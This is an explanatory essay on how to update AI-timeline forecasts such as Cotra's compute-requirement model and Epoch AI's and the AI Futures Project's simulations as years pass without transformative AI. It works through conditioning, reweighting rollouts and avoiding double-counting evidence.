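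Giving less weight to the high end needn't move the median much, because a forecaster who also gives less weight to the low end mostly narrows the distribution. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra's highest and lowest hypotheses roughly cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes her model's estimates.

Some forecasters now use measured abilities to estimate the requirement directly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A forecaster who starts from such an estimate shouldn't then use the same time horizons to lower the high end.

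### Tasks with checkable answers

Much of the 2026 evidence comes from mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can give models fast, reliable feedback in training. The long-horizon hypothesis is about work without such feedback, such as running a company. If TAI depends on that kind of work, models could do very well on proofs and programs and still be many OOMs away from TAI. Today's abilities would then be about as likely under the long-horizon hypothesis as under the medium-horizon one, and the evidence would hardly change the odds between them.

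Cotra had a related objection to forecasting from what AI can do, which she told Filan was that people can't agree on how to measure it. Someone who counts jobs might say that AI has automated 0.1% of them and that TAI is a thousand years away. Someone else might say that AI has solved vision, hearing, movement and language, and that combining them will take only a couple of years. She thought most people who reason this way are too confident in their own measure. The same problem affects the likelihoods in this section, since a proof of a famous theorem looks like most of the progress needed for TAI on some measures and almost none of it on others.

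How much this weakens the case against the high end depends largely on whether automating AI research would be enough. Much of that research is writing code and measuring the result, so models might speed it up greatly before they can do work with slow feedback. The better systems they helped to build could then learn to do that work. A reader of Cotra's 2022 revision doubted this because AI research is often limited by compute as well as people, and automated researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

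A forecaster who shares that doubt, or who thinks suitable training data is the real obstacle, can keep more probability on high compute requirements. A reviewer on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the forum post that introduced Cotra's report, recommends handling a data bottleneck this way, but would personally shift the distribution substantially towards lower amounts. The doubt supports the long-horizon hypothesis better than the evolution hypothesis, because slow feedback would increase the compute needed for training but gives no reason to think developers must search as inefficiently as natural selection did.

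## Carrying the update into dates, and repeating it

Forecasters usually want a year, so they have to compare the revised distribution of compute requirements with a projection of available compute, which is also uncertain. The resulting forecast goes out of date as years pass without TAI and as measurements replace the guesses behind the projection.

### From a requirement to a year

Epoch AI gets its dates by simulation. Each run of the simulation, which it calls a rollout, draws one requirement *T* from the updated distribution, and also one growth rate for spending, one for algorithmic efficiency and so on. TAI becomes achievable in the first year *t* for which

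$$A_t \times I_t \times F_t > T$$

where *A* is the gain in algorithmic efficiency, *I* is the money spent on the largest training run and *F* is the FLOP that a dollar buys. The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of rollouts that have crossed the line by then.

In the model, a developer spends $61 million in 2023 at 4e17 FLOP per dollar, which buys 2.4e25 FLOP. A rollout with a sampled requirement of 1e28 FLOP needs about 410 times as much. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it passes the requirement in the third year, so the rollout counts towards the probability of TAI by 2026.

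Epoch AI also caps spending at a share of the world economy. The median cap is about 0.14%, or $165 billion at the size of the 2023 economy. In the model, spending starts at $61 million and roughly triples each year, so it reaches this cap in about 2030. Growth in effective compute then slows, which helps explain why the forecast rises steeply until 2030 and slowly afterwards.

### Reading an old forecast in a later year

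The published forecast gives TAI a 10% chance by 2025, 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. Epoch AI had already lowered the probability that TAI needs little compute, because training runs up to early 2023 had not produced it. The 10% comes from rollouts in which growth between then and 2025 was enough for TAI. Those years have passed without TAI, so the 57% for 2030 still includes rollouts that turned out to be wrong.

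If *F*(*y*) is the original probability of TAI by year *y*, and TAI has not arrived by year *s*, the new probability is

$$P(\text{TAI by } y \mid \text{none by } s) = \frac{F(y)-F(s)}{1-F(s)}$$

For 2030, this gives (0.57 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 52%. The last column below applies if TAI has still not arrived by the end of 2030.

| TAI by | Published forecast | None through 2025 | None through 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
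| 2030 | 57% | 52% | 0% |
| 2050 | 85% | 83% | 65% |
| 2100 | 91% | 90% | 79% |

The absence of TAI through 2025 hardly changes the forecast, because the model assigned little probability to those years. The median moves from 2029 to just before 2030. Five more years without TAI would change the forecast much more, since the model assigns them 47 percentage points of probability.

Until January 2024, Epoch AI's charts rescaled the forecast in another way, showing the probability of each year on the assumption that TAI arrives by 2100. For the figures above, this means dividing each probability by 0.91, which raises the 57% to 63% and the 85% to 93%. Conditioning on the years that have passed also discards some outcomes and rescales the rest, but it uses the known fact that TAI didn't arrive by 2025, whereas its arrival by 2100 is only an assumption. A reader using one of the older charts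 should therefore undo the rescaling before conditioning on the years that have passed. Otherwise the chance of TAI by 2030 comes out at 58% instead of 52%.

Cotra was more cautious about the end of the century. She assumed that TAI would not arrive before 2100 if it required more compute than her evolution hypothesis predicts, so 10% of her probability is not assigned to any date. Those cases have to stay in the calculation, and their share of the probability grows slightly each time an update rules out early dates.

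Conditioning on the years that have passed without TAI can only make a median date later, but Cotra's forecast shows why the full update may make it earlier. She gave TAI about a 3% chance in the five years from 2021 and, in 2020, 15% by 2036. Removing the 3% lowers the 15% to about 12%. But at the growth rates Astral Codex Ten reports, effective compute gained 2.8 OOMs more over six years than her model expected, which brings TAI much closer under her assumptions about the compute it requires. Conditioning is fine for reading an old forecast whose inputs still look right, but if the inputs have changed, the forecaster should run the model again.

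### Updating the inputs together

A rollout combines a requirement with a rate of progress, and the absence of TAI is evidence about the two together. Suppose the requirement, in 2020 terms, is equally likely to be 1e26, 1e28.5 or 1e31 FLOP. Suppose also that present capacity, in the same terms, is equally likely to be 1e27.4 FLOP, if algorithms have improved slowly since 2020, or 1e29.6 FLOP, if they have improved fast. (These are roughly the 2020 equivalents of a run of 5e26 physical FLOP at Cotra's rate of progress and at Epoch AI's.) For simplicity, assume that TAI would certainly exist if capacity had passed the requirement.

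| Requirement (FLOP) | Slow progress, capacity 1e27.4 | Fast progress, capacity 1e29.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1e26 | TAI would exist | TAI would exist |
| 1e28.5 | 1.1 OOMs short | TAI would exist |
| 1e31 | 3.6 OOMs short | 1.4 OOMs short |

Three of the six cases remain, and two of them have slow progress, so the probability of slow progress rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This update doesn't depend on any measurement of algorithms. TAI would already have arrived in more of the fast-progress cases than the slow-progress ones, so the absence of TAI is evidence against fast progress.

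The compute requirement and the speed of progress were independent before the update but no longer are, because a requirement of 1e28.5 is now possible only with slow progress. A forecaster who updates the requirement but leaves progress at 50:50 still treats them as independent. They give 1/3 to a requirement of 1e28.5 and 1/2 to fast progress, and so give 1/6 to a combination that the update ruled out. Their forecast of dates then includes a one-in-six chance that TAI arrives immediately.

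If physical compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithms continue to improve at their slow or fast rate, the three remaining cases reach their requirements after about 1.6 years, 5.4 years and 1.4 years. Slow progress with a low requirement gives almost the same date as fast progress with a high one, which a forecaster can see only by pairing each rate of progress with each requirement.

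In a simulation, the forecaster keeps the pairs together by discarding every rollout in which TAI should already exist, along with its growth rates, spending limit and all its other sampled values. If the evidence is too weak to rule those rollouts out, the forecaster instead weights each rollout by its *L*. With an *L* of 0.2 for the three contradicted cases above, the probability of slow progress rises only to 61%, and a sixth of the weight stays on an overhang.

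The rollouts that remain overhangs after the update need new dates, because their compute already exceeds their requirement and Epoch AI's rule would place TAI in the present or the past. One remedy is to draw a waiting time from today for each of them. If the chance of finding the right method is 20% a year, for example, about half of these rollouts produce TAI within three years. It also helps to check what the overhang rollouts have in common before reweighting them, because a bug can produce what looks like evidence of an overhang. In August 2023 Epoch AI fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a small percentage of simulations.

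Joint updating matters less once somebody has measured the other inputs. If separate evidence had already made fast progress 90% likely, the absence of TAI in the first example would raise the probability of slow progress from 10% to 18%. If fast progress were already 99% likely, the probability of slow progress would rise from 1% to 2%. With a precise measurement, the forecaster can fix capacity at the measured value and update only the requirement. There would still be doubt about whether progress on language models carries over to TAI.

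Marius Hobbhahn, in a criticism quoted by Astral Codex Ten, objected that Cotra's model used single values for the price of compute and algorithmic efficiency instead of distributions. With those values fixed, the fact that transformative AI had not yet arrived could change only the estimate of how much compute it requires. If progress had been slower than the fixed values implied, her method would have wrongly treated some of the evidence for slow progress as evidence for a high requirement.

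### How newer models use the present

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) bases its compute requirement on METR's time horizons, which the project considers better evidence than comparisons with the brain. The model still projects compute and algorithmic progress, and it simulates many combinations of parameters.

The group's later method, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, makes the role of the present easier to see. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. If *U* is today's uplift, *U*\* is the uplift at which AI could replace those engineers, and *U* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

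$$d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{U^*-1}{U-1}\right)$$

Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a requirement of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These imply 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and give a date of May 2028. With an uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, the date is autumn 2027. With an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers close to a lower bound, it is spring 2030.

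With this method, a milestone can't be in the past unless the forecaster sets *U* at or above *U*\*. The estimate of today's uplift already reflects the fact that AI hasn't yet replaced the engineers, so the forecaster has no low end of the forecast to cut off. But the forecast depends heavily on that estimate, and surveys of how much faster people feel they work may be badly biased.

The August update corrected a mistake in the full, more complicated model, which had treated current progress as about what human researchers would achieve without AI's help. Once AI began to help noticeably, the model underestimated the growth in effective compute behind the observed trend. It then applied that relationship between effective compute and progress to a faster, AI-assisted future, so it predicted milestones too early.

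Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, reweighted whole rollouts in the same update. His simulations gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he thought too confident. He preferred 60% and 80%. If we take "nearly 90%" as 90% and use only these two dates, the weights are:

| Automated coder arrives | Share of rollouts | Halstead's probability | Weight per rollout |
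|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| 2030 to 2034 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 2035 or later | 10% | 20% | 2 |

Halstead used this kind of reweighting to forecast a later milestone, AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Changing only the coder's arrival dates would have lost the connection between how soon the coder arrives and how fast progress is afterwards.

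That connection can be strong. In the simulations described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), 17% of all rollouts had a particularly rapid feedback loop after AI took over its own research, compared with 35% of the rollouts in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. If 2027 passed without such a coder, discarding those rollouts would also lower the probability of a rapid feedback loop. If they made up a tenth of the total, that probability would fall from 17% to 15%.

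The direction depends on how the forecaster links the parameters. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that early arrival should go with fast progress afterwards. He suggested that late arrival might lead to extremely fast progress, because so much compute would have accumulated by then. A simulation built on his suggestion could make a rapid feedback loop more likely each year.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) filtered their simulations against a new measurement in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice its historical rate and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. From this, they calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They left the model and its parameter distributions unchanged and kept only the trajectories that matched this figure. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher,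 which could replace even the best human AI researchers, was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because the trajectories that matched both figures were accelerating less steeply.

This is the same operation as discarding rollouts in which TAI should already exist, but the evidence is much more informative. Before the measurement, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 rollouts would remain, and these would have unusual combinations of parameters. A result this unlikely is also evidence that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in its parameters and structure, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusions.

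The group's previous updates also moved its dates earlier in response to measurements. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August forecast moved it to November 2027 and gave a 10% chance by January 2027. If January comes without an automated coder, that alone would lower the chance of one by November 2027 from 50% to 44%. The measurements since August support an earlier date much more strongly than that would support a later one.

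Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff and Epoch AI's GATE, a model of how AI automation affects the economy, stay closer to Cotra's model. According to AI Futures Project, both set the training requirement as she did, then divide AI research into many tasks and estimate the gap in effective compute between automating 20% of them and automating all of them. The date from Davidson's model, the successor to Cotra's, moved to 2030 when John Crox put in newer growth rates. GATE's median settings gave AGI in 2034. Forecasters can also check the 20% stage against the present, since a simulation may reach it too early even if full automation is still years away in it.

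In an optional part of Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), simulated investors are uncertain how compute translates into automation and revise their beliefs as they observe outcomes. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment compared with the standard version, in which investors foresee everything. If compute grows and little automation follows, these investors have reason to spend less, which would delay later training runs.

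That learning happens inside the simulated future, whereas conditioning on the absence of TAI uses real-world evidence to choose between simulations. A forecaster could do both by letting the investors' doubts affect how compute grows in each rollout, then discarding the rollouts that don't match the present.

### Cotra's taper at 2026 capacity

Cotra's taper needs new endpoints in 2026. A reasonable replacement starts at the compute developers have been using for about three years (5e25 physical FLOP with 2023 methods) and ends at what they can now afford for one run (4e27 physical FLOP with 2026 methods). If algorithms improved threefold a year, the new taper starts at about 1e27 FLOP in 2020 terms, which is where Cotra's ended, and runs to about 3e30.

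The calculation also needs her distributions from before she updated them. Bell curves in OOMs, with a standard deviation of 3.6 for the lifetime hypothesis and 4.5 for the others, reproduce the losses she reported in 2020. They are approximations, because her lifetime curve has a longer tail towards high requirements and her evolution curve has a longer tail towards low ones. The evolution hypothesis should therefore lose slightly more than the table shows. The starting weights were recovered earlier by undoing her update, and include 6.8% for the lifetime hypothesis and 21.3% for the short-horizon hypothesis.

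| Hypothesis | Lost in 2020 | Lost in 2026 | Cotra's weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 30% | 68% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Short-horizon | 10% | 31% | 20% | 17.4% |
| Genome | under 5% | 15% | 10% | 9.7% |
| Medium-horizon | under 5% | 11% | 30% | 30.7% |
| Long-horizon | under 5% | 2% | 15% | 16.8% |
| Evolution | under 5% | under 1% | 10% | 11.4% |
| Above all six | none | none | 10% | 11.4% |

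The lifetime hypothesis loses by far the largest share of its probability. The short-horizon hypothesis loses more in absolute terms, about 6.7 percentage points compared with 4.6 for the lifetime hypothesis, because it started with three times the weight. The genome and medium-horizon hypotheses were almost unaffected in 2020 but now lose a noticeable part of their low ends. In total, the taper removes about 16% of the original distribution.

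The order of the losses doesn't depend on the exact endpoints. If the taper starts at Grok 4's run, worth 1.2e29 FLOP in 2020 terms, the lifetime hypothesis loses 78% and the short-horizon hypothesis loses 40%. If algorithms improved at Cotra's rate of only 30% a year, both endpoints are lower, and the losses are 52% and 20%.

If effective compute keeps growing by a factor of 10.7 a year, the amount developers can afford will rise from 1e30.5 FLOP at the end of 2026 to 1e34.6 FLOP at the end of 2030. The probability that they can afford enough compute for TAI by then would be 38%, compared with 48% without the update. About 9 of those 38 percentage points come from requirements that developers can already afford, and those cases need a waiting time, as before. Assuming Cotra's rate of progress both since 2020 and in the future, the probability by the end of 2030 is 18%.

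Updating the two rates of progress together makes little difference here. If they start at 50:50, the slow one rises only to 52%, because the taper removes 10% of the distribution under slow progress and 16% under fast progress. In the example with three requirements, a third of the probability lay between the two capacities, but much less of Cotra's distribution lies between them because it is so wide. The choice between 18% and 38% has to be based on measurements of algorithmic progress, which favour the faster rate.

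The evolution hypothesis gains only because these weights leave out the evidence from what AI systems can do.

### Repeating the update

Each repetition should start from the distribution and weights as they were before any update on the absence of TAI. A taper describes all the evidence up to its date, so next year's taper will include this year's evidence and has to replace this year's taper.

Suppose a forecaster applied Cotra's taper in 2020 and moved both its ends up by one OOM in each of the next three years. The multiplier for a requirement of 1e27 would be 1 in 2020, 0.75 in 2021, 0.5 in 2022 and 0.25 in 2023. The correct multiplier in 2023 is 0.25. Applying each taper to the previous year's result would give 0.09, the product of all four multipliers, because it counts the early years up to three times.

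A forecaster can start from last year's distribution if they add only the new year's evidence. In this example, that means multiplying by 0.25/0.5, the ratio of the new multiplier to the old one. Epoch AI's arrival-rate method also allows this, because each period at a given level of compute contributes its own factor. But the shortcut fails if an estimate of past capacity changes. At Cotra's rate of progress, the largest run of 2023 was worth about 1e26 FLOP in 2020 terms, and at the threefold rate it was worth over 1e27. A forecaster who switches from one rate to the other has to recalculate the evidence from every earlier year, which is easiest to do from the original distribution.

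A forecaster can also count the same years twice when turning the requirement into dates. If they have already updated the requirement on training runs through 2026, they should start the simulation of future years from today. If they start it in 2023 and discard every rollout in which TAI arrives by 2026, a requirement that should have kept half its probability loses all of it. They can account for 2023 to 2026 by revising the requirement or by conditioning the dates, but should not do both.

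A compute requirement extrapolated from current AI systems' abilities needs no taper if the estimate already reflects how far those abilities fall short of transformative AI. To repeat the forecast, the forecaster measures the abilities again and replaces the old measurement.

New research can also change the original distribution, for example by showing that brains perform more computation than Cotra thought. The forecaster should make that change before applying the current taper.

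If effective compute grows about tenfold in the next year and TAI doesn't arrive, both ends of the 2026 taper move up by one order of magnitude. The total probability removed from Cotra's original distribution then rises from 16% to 21%, and the lifetime hypothesis will have lost 77% of its probability instead of 68%.
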